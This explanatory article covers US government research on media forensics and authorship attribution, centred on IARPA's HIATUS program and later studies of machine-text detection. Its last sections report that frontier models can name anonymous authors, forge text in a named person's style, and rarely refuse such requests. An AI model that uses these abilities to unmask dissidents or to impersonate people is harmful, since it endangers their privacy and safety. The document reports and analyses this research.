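# IARPA's HIATUS program and US government research on AI-generated text and media

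## US research on manipulated media and on language before 2022

HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) is a US research program that began in 2022. It funds teams to build software that can identify who wrote a text or disguise its author's style. The program's designers counted machines among the possible authors, so the software must also distinguish human writing from the output of a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

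HIATUS draws on two older lines of government research. One studied faked pictures, video and sound, and added text late. The other studied foreign-language text and had nothing to do with fakes.

### IARPA, DARPA and how they run a program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), runs HIATUS. ODNI announced the program in *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022). IARPA serves the eighteen organizations of the US intelligence community, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence offices of departments such as State and the Treasury. The older Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does similar work for the Department of Defense. Both agencies mostly pay outsiders, such as universities and contractors, to do the research.

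*Welcome to the HIATUS Proposers' Day!*, which IARPA officials presented to possible bidders in January 2022, describes how the agency runs its programs. A program manager on a limited term sets a measurable goal, and the agency publishes a call for proposals, usually leaving 45 to 60 days for replies. Reviewers judge each proposal against the call, not against other proposals. IARPA then pays several competing teams, known as performers, to work on the same problem. A separate test team scores their software on hidden data, which matters because a detector can learn the quirks of its training examples and then fail on other data. IARPA generally does not let a contractor test a program and compete in it at the same time.

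IARPA programs run for three to five years. Successful results are then supposed to go to an agency that wants them, a step officials call transition. By IARPA's own count, 70 percent of its completed research reaches government partners, but that figure doesn't measure how much analysts use the results. DARPA's programs on manipulated media followed much the same plan.

### Detection, attribution, characterization and provenance

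Suppose a website runs a false story about a violent protest outside the US Capitol, with a captioned photograph of a crowd. Detection means deciding whether a machine made or altered any of it. For example, a language model may have written the story, or someone may have pasted a burning car into the photograph. Attribution means deciding which person, group or model produced it, regardless of the byline. Characterization means judging whether the maker had a malicious purpose, since a satirist and a foreign intelligence service can use the same software.

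Provenance is a record of where content came from and how it changed, attached by those who made or edited it. For example, a camera might sign a photograph when it is taken, and editing software might add a note that it was cropped. Detection, attribution and characterization all work from the finished item, whereas provenance depends on someone having attached the record beforehand. Many authentic photographs have no such record.

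None of this shows whether the story is true. A reporter can use a language model to write about a real protest, and someone can make up a protest and write about it without one. The photograph may also be unaltered but have a false caption.

### MediFor: many checks, one score

DARPA started its Media Forensics program, MediFor, in 2016. The US government had long relied on imagery from its own collection systems, whose integrity it could vouch for. By then, according to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, people everywhere were taking and sharing pictures, and even fairly unskilled users could alter them convincingly. Forensic tools existed, but they each did only part of the job, and none worked at scale. DARPA wanted a single platform that would find manipulations in an image or video, show how they were made and assess the integrity of the image or video as a whole.

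Researchers in DARPA's Media Forensics (MediFor) program built separate checks for three kinds of integrity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023). The digital check covers inconsistencies in the pixels, the physical check covers violations of the laws of physics, and the semantic check covers conflicts with other sources of information. An image with shadows falling in two directions under one sun would fail the physical check.

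One tool finds splices, where someone has pasted part of one picture into another. It learns how the optical properties of a pasted region differ from those of its background. It then gives every pixel a value from 0 to 255, producing a grey map in which the suspect areas are brightest. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* describes another check, based on weather. Researchers took images with reliable times and places, looked up the weather for each, and trained a neural network to estimate the weather from the pixels alone. A photograph of a dry, bright sky would then stand out if its caption placed it in a rainstorm. For prominent people such as the president, DARPA also modeled how the real person moves the head and face, so that software could compare a suspect video with those movements.

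Each check produces a number, and other algorithms combine the numbers into a single score. Matt Turek, the DARPA manager in charge, called this a "summary integrity score" in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. An analyst with a very large number of files can start with the lowest scores. Combining the checks also makes forgery harder, because an edit that leaves no trace in the pixels may still leave the lighting incorrect.

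The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran the tests. Performers used such different methods that it was hard to design one fair evaluation for all of them, according to NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Design* (2020). Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, put the typical detection rate for image manipulations at 80 percent, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. People caught about 60 percent of deepfakes.

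How useful it is to catch 80 percent of fakes while wrongly flagging 10 percent of genuine images depends on how rare fakes are. If one image in a hundred is fake, then among 1,000 images such a detector catches 8 of the 10 fakes and also flags 99 of the 990 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. People can use its scores to choose which images to examine first, but the scores are a poor basis for concluding that an image is fake.

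### SemaFor: looking for errors of meaning

MediFor wound down in 2020, and DARPA followed it the same year with Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which ran until September 2024 according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Turek complained that existing detectors were statistical, narrow or both. His example for text was GLTR, a 2019 tool from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard researchers that marks each word by how easily a language model could have predicted it. Language models at the time chose more predictable words than people do, and GLTR's marks made this difference visible.

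Traces of this kind fade as generators improve, and a determined forger can remove them sooner. DARPA's *SemaFor* says that a little extra data, computing power or algorithm development is often enough to fool a statistical detector. But generators also made mistakes of meaning. A program that drew faces might give a woman two different earrings because it had learned what earrings look like but not that they usually match. DARPA saw this as an advantage for the defender, because the forger has to get every detail right when even one or a few mistakes can reveal a fake.

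That holds only as long as generators keep making such mistakes. Turek told DARPA (2021) that it was "currently" very hard for an automated generator to get all of the semantics correct. The claim also depends on honest material being consistent, which it often isn't, as when an editor runs an old file photograph with a new story. Software can also misread a picture and find a contradiction that isn't there. In his 2019 briefing, Turek asked bidders to say how they would deal with such errors.

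The same briefing illustrates SemaFor's three kinds of algorithm with an invented news item. A newswire story under the name Bob Smith describes a "vast, violent group" protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. The story comes with a photograph, a video and an audio clip in which a speaker thanks the crowd for coming out on a beautiful spring day.

The semantic detection algorithm compares these parts. They all indicate that there was a protest, but nothing in the pictures or sound supports the word "violent", and the weather doesn't match. The attribution algorithm checks the byline and finds that the stated source is wrong, because Smith covers technology, the vocabulary suggests a different writer, and the real newswire uses images differently. The characterization algorithm then labels the story malicious because of the number of inconsistencies, the unsupported "violent" and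 the false claim to come from a credible news organization.

Attribution in this sense is much easier than identifying an unknown author, since it can show that Bob Smith did not write the story without naming the person who did. One finished SemaFor tool assigns a news article to one of 30 news sites by the way each site compresses its images. It assumes that the article came from one of the 30, so it cannot identify a forger outside the list. Characterization is less reliable still, because it infers a purpose from content. Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media to cause a negative reaction in the real world, and the closest existing measure he could offer was sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by emotional tone.

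In March 2021 DARPA named four teams to write the algorithms, led by Kitware, SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley. Lockheed Martin was to combine their outputs into one system with explanations an analyst could follow, and PAR Government Systems was to run the tests. Other groups, including Google and NVIDIA, studied what an adversary might do next and set challenge problems. DARPA planned an evaluation every eight months, starting with single news articles and moving on to social media posts and whole collections of stories.

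DARPA's targets tightened over three phases, from detecting 80 percent of fakes with a 10 percent false alarm rate to detecting 90 percent with a 5 percent rate. If one item in a hundred were fake, even a detector that met the final target would raise about 50 false alarms for every 9 fakes it caught.

The program started further behind on text than on images and audio. Turek's list of baselines had detection figures for images and audio, but its only figure for text was a 90 percent score at recognizing entities, such as the people and places a text mentions. By March 2024, DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* listed three detectors of machine-generated text, meaning text written wholly or partly by a language model. Researchers at Arizona State University were the contacts for all three.

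One detector covers seven generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and needs no labeled examples from the generator it targets, which is useful when an adversary's model is unknown. Another analyzes Twitter timelines, because a single tweet is too short for most detectors. It measures changes in style along the timeline and estimates whether and when a machine took over the account. The last, J-Guard, adds cues from the conventions of journalism to existing detectors so that deliberately altered text is less likely to evade them.

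J-Guard is the only one of the three for which the catalog gives a number: under attack, its performance falls by an average of "as low as 7%". That figure is hard to use because it is a best case and is given without the performance before the attack. The catalog reports neither a false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly calls machine-generated) nor any scores from PAR's tests. J-Guard and the Twitter tool both rely on style, although SemaFor's founding idea was to get beyond statistical traces by checking one medium against another. A text on its own offers much less to check.

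### MATERIAL and BETTER: helping analysts read

IARPA's own language programs addressed a different problem. The intelligence agencies had far more foreign text and speech than they had people able to understand it. MATERIAL, launched in October 2017 for 47 months, dealt with languages that have little training data. Its nine languages included Pashto, Somali, Kazakh and Georgian. In an example from IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022), an analyst types "air attack" in English and the system searches a store of Pashto documents and recordings. It uses speech recognition to turn the recordings into text and machine translation to work between the two languages, then gives the analyst short English summaries that show why each item is relevant. Testers scored the whole system on whether it found all the relevant items with few false alarms.

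IARPA (2021) wrote that the performers "exceeded expectations", but published no scores with the claim. It also reported that scientists at a Johns Hopkins University workshop in summer 2021 adapted the program's baseline models to Chinese, Russian and Farsi, which is better evidence that the work was of use.

BETTER ran from October 2019 to March 2023 and analyzed documents in more depth. Its systems extracted events and the people, places and organizations involved in them. From a news report of a protest, for example, an analyst might learn who marched, where, and what the police did. The systems then used these facts to improve the search for related documents, and adjusted to the analyst's feedback. According to IARPA's *BETTER*, performers got no training data in the foreign languages, so a system had to learn from a small amount of English and apply what it learned to other languages.

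Neither program aimed to identify who had written a text. A search engine or event extractor should find the same fact however it is worded, so an author's habits of phrasing are mostly a nuisance. HIATUS, by contrast, needed methods that ignore the subject and keep the phrasing. Even so, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California worked on both language programs and later on HIATUS, and Tim McKinnon, listed as MATERIAL's manager in January 2022, became the manager of HIATUS.

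### The deepfake prize of 2019

Congress had meanwhile tried to involve IARPA directly in detecting fakes. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which President Trump signed on December 20, 2019, provided for a contest with up to $5 million in prizes for technology that automatically detects "machine-manipulated media". According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), the Director of National Intelligence was responsible for the contest. Strout (2019) reported in *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* that IARPA was to start it.

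The prize covered video, audio and images, but not text. A separate section of the same law, now in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, defines machine-generated text as a category of its own. Congress passed it almost three years before HIATUS began. It ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report within 180 days on how foreign governments might use such text and on any research into detecting it, including IARPA's.

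In a December 2019 notice, IARPA said Congress had directed it to lead this work, but it is unclear whether the agency ever held the contest or paid out any of the $5 million.

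## How HIATUS was designed to identify human and machine authors

IARPA planned for machine-generated text from the start of HIATUS, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the January 2022 briefing for possible bidders, the first use IARPA listed for the program concerned malicious influence campaigns, "including those utilizing machine generated text". The next month, program manager Tim McKinnon said in Defense One's *AI Could Match 'Fingerprints' of Texts To Their Authors* that if a machine was writing disinformation online, the software might detect this and help an analyst work out which groups were responsible.

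The call for proposals followed on February 25. IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022) specified that each main test set would contain about 200 human authors and 200 machine authors. A machine author was a language model that the test team would fine-tune (train further) on writing from one source, such as a hobbyists' forum, so that its posts would blend in with the real ones. The team would also hire people to write posts for the same forum. Given a few texts by one author, human or machine, a performer's software had to find that author's other texts.

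This plan assumes that each model has its own recognizable style, as a person does. Even if that is true, matching two posts to the same model identifies the group behind them only if no one else uses that model.

ODNI announced the program on September 27, 2022. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the six lead performers were Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. ODNI counted more than 20 organizations, including the lead performers' partners. The test team came from two Department of Energy national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, and from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security.

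### The trilemma

IARPA wanted attribution software that needed little human effort, drew on a wide range of stylistic features and could explain its results. Each existing method lacked one of these, a problem IARPA called the HIATUS trilemma.

A forensic linguist who compares texts by hand can notice almost any habit of phrasing and explain why it matters, but the work is slow and few people can do it. Older statistical methods, such as logistic regression, are automatic and fairly easy to inspect, but they need a lot of writing from each author, and someone has to choose the features to count in advance. Neural language models are fast and can learn features that nobody listed, but they are too complex for a person to follow.

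In the same Nextgov interview, which Defense One carried, McKinnon said that users needed to verify that a model was not "picking up on spurious stuff". The obvious danger is that a model relies on topic. People often write about the same few subjects, so a model can score well by matching two posts about baking, then fail when the same person writes about politics. IARPA ruled out methods that relied only on features people had chosen in advance. In practice, this pushed teams towards neural models, which they then had to make explainable.

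### The three tasks

Every team had to build software for all three tasks: a stylistic feature space, attribution and authorship privacy.

A stylistic feature space is a numerical map in which texts by the same author should lie close together, whatever their topic, genre or language. *Separating Style from Substance* (Fincke and Boschee, 2024) describes how the University of Southern California built one for its system, SADIRI. A language model converts up to the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a document into a list of numbers. The more similar two lists are, the more likely it is that one person wrote both documents.

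The model learns this from pairs of documents by known authors. To keep it from relying on topic, Fincke and Boschee chose the two documents by each author that differed most in subject. They also grouped the training data so that the model often had to tell apart people writing about similar subjects. Matching by subject then gives the wrong answer, so the model has to find something else that an author's texts have in common.

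To test a feature space, the test team takes a document and ranks a large collection of others by similarity to it. Success@8 is the share of searches with at least one document by the same author in the top eight results, and Success@1 counts only the top result. IARPA also required that the feature space make it possible to tell human-written documents from machine-generated ones.

For attribution, the software must identify which documents in a collection are by a given author. It gives each document a confidence score between 0 and 1, and those above a chosen threshold count as matches. The true accept rate is the share of the author's texts that it matches, and the false accept rate is the share of other people's texts that it matches. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so IARPA set its targets in pairs, such as 85 percent true accepts at 10 percent false accepts. The collections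 contain an unknown number of authors. IARPA's *Industry Questions and Government Responses* (2022) explains that in some tests the author has no other document in the collection, so any match is wrong.

The software must also explain its matches. Many existing tools highlight the words that most influenced a model, but IARPA considered this inadequate because users can't tell from a highlighted phrase which habit of style it shows. A more useful explanation might be that both authors put "however" in the middle of a sentence and rarely use contractions. IARPA wanted the explanations to serve both analysts without linguistic training who need to spot bad matches and experts doing a closer study. As one test, it suggested having people reorder the top results using only the explanations, then comparing their accuracy with the software's.

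Authorship privacy means rewriting a text so that its style no longer points to its author, while its meaning stays the same. IARPA wanted this for people who could be in danger if someone traced their writing to them. The test team runs the rewritten texts through other teams' attribution software and measures how far the true accept rate falls. The targets for the three phases were falls of 20, 40 and 70 percent, with less human help in each phase. People and software also check that the text still reads well and keeps its meaning.

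A privacy system could pass most of these checks by giving everyone the same bland style. To prevent this, IARPA required that texts from different authors remain distinct after rewriting. Several texts from one author should still look like one person's work.

Attribution and privacy competed directly. A team could use its own attribution software to find what its privacy software had missed, and then be tested against its rivals' software in the official tests.

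### Phases and targets

The phases moved from long English texts to short ones in several languages. Short texts contain less evidence of style, so the software was to get more samples of each author's writing. The call set these main conditions and attribution targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 18 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Languages | English | English and one other | English and three others |
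| New text length | Long: over 700 words | Medium: about 100–200 words | Short: about 20–30 words |
| Sample texts per author | 1–3 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Success@8, long texts | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Success@1, long texts | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| True accepts at false accepts, long texts | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% | 90% at 1% |
| The same, medium texts | – | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% |
| The same, short texts | – | – | 85% at 10% |

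These targets were much stricter than the tentative ones in the January briefing, where IARPA had allowed false accept rates of 50, 30 and 10 percent for long texts.

The plan changed again once work began. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024) gives the program's length as 45 months instead of 42, with the English phase extended to 21 months. IARPA's *HIATUS HRS foreground data* (2025) lists the added languages as Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In the data IARPA collected, "long" English texts have at least 350 words, half the planned minimum, and "short" ones have 20 to 100.

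The table of targets has no score for separating human from machine text, so a team could meet every target in the call without being able to tell whether an author it had matched was a person or a model. At the January briefing, IARPA had called this distinction "an important aspect of attribution" and said the test team would check it, but the original plan gives no standard for judging how well the software does it. On its *Experiments* page, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, now lists detecting AI-generated text as one of the program's main functions.

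IARPA also dropped documents written partly by a person and partly by a machine from the plan. Its January phase table included these hybrid documents in Phase 1 and a "mixture of human and machine" in the later phases. The February table has one author per document until Phase 3, when some longer documents have several, and it doesn't mention a human and a machine writing together. IARPA gave no reason for this, though it had warned bidders that details might change.

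The call did not rule out documents written partly by people and partly by machines, but it set no test for them. When a bidder asked what software should do with a document by several authors, IARPA answered that the software should give a high rank to other texts by one or more of those authors. Software can do that without identifying which passages a machine wrote.

### What the targets mean in a large collection

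An analyst might search 100,000 documents for 10 by a particular author. Software that meets the Phase 1 target for long texts, 85 percent true accepts at 10 percent false accepts, would find 8 or 9 of the 10. It would also wrongly match about 10,000 documents by other people, so fewer than one match in a thousand would be correct. Software that meets the final target, 90 percent true accepts at 1 percent false accepts, would find 9 and wrongly match about 1,000, so more than 99 percent of its matches would still be wrong.

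An analyst cannot treat a match from such a search as an identification. The same software is far more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the set of documents. If 10 of 200 documents were by the author, software that met the final target would produce 9 correct matches and about 2 false ones.

In a large collection, ranking matters more than the threshold. An analyst can't read 1,000 matches closely but can read the eight most similar documents, so IARPA also used Success@8. Even at the final target of 95 percent, as many as seven of those eight may be by other people. The ranking also returns eight documents even when the author wrote nothing else in the collection.

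The analyst therefore needs the explanations to decide which results to keep. If an explanation shows that two texts share little besides their subject, the analyst can reject the match. Explanations can mislead, because among 100,000 documents some by different people will share several habits of style by chance. A list of shared habits is good evidence only if the analyst knows how common those habits are.

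### Published results

IARPA has released HIATUS development data, which it calls HRS. IARPA's *HIATUS Phase 1 HRS Data* (2024) describes the first set, HRS1. The test team took about 37,000 English documents from websites with board game reviews, do-it-yourself instructions, citizen journalism, and forum posts on literature and science. Recruited writers added 855 more in the same styles. Many of these writers worked in several genres, which let the team test whether authors could be matched across genres. This is hard to test with ordinary web data because one person's writing in different genres rarely carries the same name.

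In an example from *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025), one recruit wrote a news story about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria and instructions for making a curtain tie-back. Given the tie-back instructions, the software should find the earthquake story rather than another person's instructions for making a rug.

Fincke and Boschee's SADIRI reached an average Success@8 of 66 percent on HRS1 when both texts were in the same genre, and 37 percent when the genres differed. A similar model without their selection of training data scored 57 and 23 percent. The selection helped more on the harder cross-genre task, which suggests that the model without it had relied heavily on topic.

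Agarwal and colleagues, also at the University of Southern California, then replaced SADIRI's language model with a much larger one and added a second step. The first step compares the numerical lists and picks 100 candidates. In the second, another model reads each candidate alongside the original text and reorders the candidates. These changes raised cross-genre Success@8 on HRS1 to 48 percent. In the same tests, the original SADIRI scored 26 percent and a standard keyword search scored zero.

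On HRS2, which has medium-length texts, the new system scored 68 percent. HRS2 has different genres, and each search covered about 7,400 documents instead of more than 30,000, so this score doesn't show that shorter texts are easier to attribute. The samples are also small. Recruits wrote all the query texts, and HRS2 has only 37 of them.

Raytheon BBN's results appear much better, but they come from tests on only parts of HRS1. *Improved Authorship Attribution with a Combination of Neural and Large-Margin Contrastive Criteria*, by Kandula, Qiu and colleagues, reports that a combination of several models had equal error rates of 1.5 percent within a genre and 6 percent across genres. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches the software misses equals the share of false matches it accepts. Across genres, the software therefore accepted 94 percent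 of true matches and 6 percent of false ones, which is better than the Phase 1 target.

The two teams' results don't necessarily conflict. With 34,000 candidate documents, a false accept rate of 6 percent would still put about 2,000 wrong documents above the threshold, and the right one would miss the top eight if just eight of those scored higher.

None of these scores measures how well the systems recognize machine authors. The labeled documents in HRS come from recruited people, and the test team removed any it suspected were machine-written. In Phase 1 it excluded documents that scored 0.8 or more on a Lawrence Livermore detector. This filter may also have removed some human writing that resembled machine text, making the set less varied than real human writing.

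According to IARPA, from Phase 2 writers had to work in an online editor that recorded how they typed, with their consent. The test team checked its own data by using the typing records along with the text to catch anything writers had pasted or retyped from an AI tool. Performers' software could not have access to such typing records.

The official tests used separate data, called HTS, which IARPA kept hidden from performers. Performers could study HRS as they worked, but the test team ran their finished software on HTS, which has different labeled authors. IARPA also planned for HTS to include the 200 machine authors and to be much larger, with at least 20 collections of documents per language against about five in HRS. A system could easily score lower on HTS than on HRS. Kandula and colleagues wrote that their system had "top performance in multiple official IARPA evaluations", but gave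 no scores from them. IARPA does not appear to have published any official scores either, so outsiders can't tell whether any team met the targets.

### How HIATUS differs from SemaFor

HIATUS works on text alone, whereas SemaFor looked for contradictions between a story's words, pictures and sound. IARPA excluded any method that relied on images, posting times or links between accounts, and the test team hid such information during tests. Performers could use it only while building their systems, for example by using an account name to tell that two training posts had the same author.

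Because of this rule, a good score has to come from the writing itself. The rule also fits cases where other evidence is missing or false, such as a leaked memo or a set of accounts made to look unrelated. But an analyst usually has some other evidence, so HIATUS scores don't show how well an analyst could do with all the available evidence. HIATUS also can't catch a fake the way SemaFor might, by noticing that a well-written story doesn't match its photograph.

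HIATUS only links texts that seem to have the same author. It does not assess intent, whereas SemaFor had algorithms to label an item malicious. An analyst can use HIATUS to identify the author of an anonymous post only if the analyst already knows who wrote one of the linked texts. The software works the same way on a propagandist's writing as on a dissident's, and a hostile government could use similar software to find the dissident. The privacy task addresses this danger.

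## What ChatGPT changed for analysts who need to detect machine text

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after ODNI announced HIATUS. IARPA had planned for hostile groups that used language models, but now US intelligence agencies wanted to use them too. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023), a notice dated July 31, IARPA asked outsiders what they knew about problems that could affect "the safe use of large language models (LLMs) by intelligence analysts".

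IARPA followed in November 2023 with a call for proposals for a program named BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). IARPA's *BENGAL* lists five performers: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. The last two also lead HIATUS teams. Proposals were due in February 2024, but IARPA gives 2026 as the start of the two-year effort.

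Some BENGAL teams work on hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that models produce. Others try to stop users from piecing together sensitive information out of harmless facts. The program also covers "poisoned" sources, a problem related to machine text. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize 10,000 foreign posts about an election, and one group wrote 2,000 of them. The summary may present that group's message as public opinion, and the analyst may never read the posts. BENGAL teams are to judge the quality of sources and infer their intentions. IARPA does not list detecting machine text among the program's aims, and detection alone wouldn't solve the problem, since honest people also post text that a model wrote.

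### People and early detectors

Before ChatGPT spread, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied how well people spot machine text. HIATUS paid for part of the work. In a game, students in an AI course read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing and usually switched to a language model's text at a random point. The students tried to pick the first machine-written sentence. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) reports that they were exactly right 23.4 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. When a passage contained machine text, 72.3 percent of their choices were machine-written sentences, though often not the first.

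Players who got a guide and earned course credit for their scores improved with practice, while a control group didn't. Bad grammar was the least reliable clue. Errors of common sense, such as a recipe step that adds cream when the ingredients include none, were among the most reliable. DARPA had hoped to exploit the same kind of mistake in its SemaFor program. But most of the text came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and players were already worse at detecting text from its larger version than from its smaller one, so their skill is probably much less useful now.

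The Pennsylvania group then assembled more than 6 million texts from 11 language models and ran 12 software detectors on them (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024, *RAID*). They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human texts, then measured how much machine text it caught. The best, a commercial product called Originality, caught 85 percent of undisguised machine text. Another, ZeroGPT, wrongly flagged at least 16.9 percent of human texts at every threshold.

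Detectors' performance varied widely around the averages. Binoculars, a free detector, caught 99.6 percent of ChatGPT's text but only 45.2 percent of the text from an open model called MPT. Changing a generator's settings could lower a detector's accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and deliberately disguising the text also lowered accuracy by a large amount. An adversary can choose both the model and the settings, so an analyst can't expect a detector to match its average performance.

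### Authorship style as a detector

In 2025 the group turned RAID into a competition, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The group gave teams the RAID data to train on, and HIATUS again paid part of the cost. Nine teams entered. Leidos, a HIATUS performer, and Pangram, a detection company, both caught over 99 percent of machine text at a 5 percent false positive rate. On disguised text they caught 97.7 percent.

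These scores were so much higher partly because the test used the same models, kinds of writing and disguises as the training data. The data also contained giveaways, such as numbered steps that appeared in the machine-written recipes but not in the human ones. When the organizers cleaned up the worst cases, the score of a detector they had trained fell from about 93 percent to 90 percent. They warned that good scores under these conditions don't carry over to unfamiliar models.

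Leidos had trained ordinary classifiers to separate human from machine text. Raytheon BBN, another HIATUS performer, and the University of Oregon entered a system that did this using a stylistic feature space like those built for HIATUS. It detected 91.8 percent of machine text, and 82.6 percent when the text was disguised.

Without official HIATUS scores, this test is useful evidence. Software built to recognize authors can also detect machine-written text, but here it did worse than software built only for detection. Its results also varied greatly with the type of writing, and it caught 99.9 percent of machine-written book summaries and scientific abstracts but only 75.7 percent of machine-written Reddit posts, which are much closer to what an influence campaign would produce.

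### General models match the specialists

By late 2026 an analyst no longer needed a special detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a document and a short prompt asking who had written it, with no web access and no examples to compare. In 2024, GPT-4o had labeled the wording correctly in 55 percent of a sample of 860 documents, little better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94 percent.

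On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram's current detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, which found the company's detector no more accurate than its rivals and much more expensive. At list price, it cost $376 per 1,000 documents, compared with $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

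Earlier detectors were hard to use because their false alarms outnumbered real finds, and a false positive rate near zero removes that problem. But the documents averaged 751 words, and the false positive count excluded foreign-language text and web pages of doubtful origin. Intelligence analysts often work with such material, and with much shorter posts. Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human, although some of those flagged may have been machine-written. Open models, which an agency could run on its own computers, did worse. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83 percent on the smaller sample.

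Desai and colleagues also asked the models which company's system had produced a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI systems, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other developers' systems. It and two other strong models attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

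For a few large developers, these results support IARPA's assumption that each model has its own style, but they weaken it for the rest. An analyst who traced posts to "Claude" might be looking at the output of a Chinese open model.

### Naming people from a single text

The same study found that general models can often name the human author of a text. HIATUS software needs sample texts by the author it is looking for, while these models use what they learned in training. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. It reported a confidence of 25 percent or more for about a quarter of the public texts, and it was right on 87 percent of those.

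Success depended mostly on how much the author had already published. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2 percent of comments by those with none. A foreign operative with a new account and no public writing is therefore very hard to identify this way, while a dissident who blogged for years under a real name before going anonymous is in much more danger. The companies' safeguards would offer little protection, since Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2 percent of requests.

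The models used content as well as style, although IARPA had told HIATUS performers to avoid relying on content. To test how much the topic alone revealed, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only topic keywords for 34 scientific papers and asked who worked on such problems. The model named an author for 12 percent of the papers. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author for 76 percent. The full text also includes a paper's methods and the work it cites, so the higher figure does not measure style alone.

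Models also did well at identifying a paper's author from a few candidates whom a reviewer might suspect, a task tested in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026). They found signs of authorship that human reviewers could not reliably detect.

Rewriting a text with AI gave partial protection. It lowered Opus 5.5's success rate from 16.8 to 10.4 percent on Reddit comments, and from about 41 to 15 percent on a smaller set of private reviews. Well-known writers usually remained identifiable. Of 34 stories by authors Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards. HIATUS's privacy task was aimed at defeating software that matches texts by style, so a rewrite that hides an author's phrasing could meet the task's targets and still leave enough content for a general model to identify the author.

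An analyst also has to consider forgery, because a match in style is weaker evidence when anyone can ask a model for an imitation. Researchers had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 45 percent of the 166 users who were familiar to the model and whom it had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the intended victim. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool other software or a person who knew the victim.

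### Who chose the words and who had the ideas

In August 2026 Pangram's detector labeled a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller entirely machine-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The *Journal*'s opinion editor defended the article, saying it gave the investor's genuine opinion. That defense did not contradict the detector's label, which concerned who chose the words rather than whose argument it was.

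*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts this dispute and presents a detector for the origin of a text's ideas. The software first reduces a document to an outline, in which each item has a role, such as "event account" or "evaluation", and a short description of what the passage says. The researchers trained a model on a million such outlines after paraphrasing them to remove the original wording. No large collection of texts records who had the ideas, so they used Pangram's labels for who wrote the words and assumed that whoever wrote each document also had its ideas.

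IdeaLens was tested on documents that language models wrote from human plans of increasing detail, to check that its results depended on the ideas. It flagged 95 percent of the documents as having machine ideas when the model received only a topic, but 7 percent when the model received a full outline of a human document. Pangram still flagged 92 percent of the documents written from full outlines, correctly, because a machine had written every word.

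The researchers also ran a small test of the reverse case, in which 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of machine-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of the stories and Pangram flagged 8 percent. IdeaLens was trained on documents of at least 500 words, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on social media posts. General models can also identify the source of the ideas, and Fable 5.2 did so correctly for 97 percent of the 860-document sample.

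The same split appears in peer review. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) considers reviews that a person wrote but that include an insight from a model. A detector based only on wording would classify such a review as human-written.

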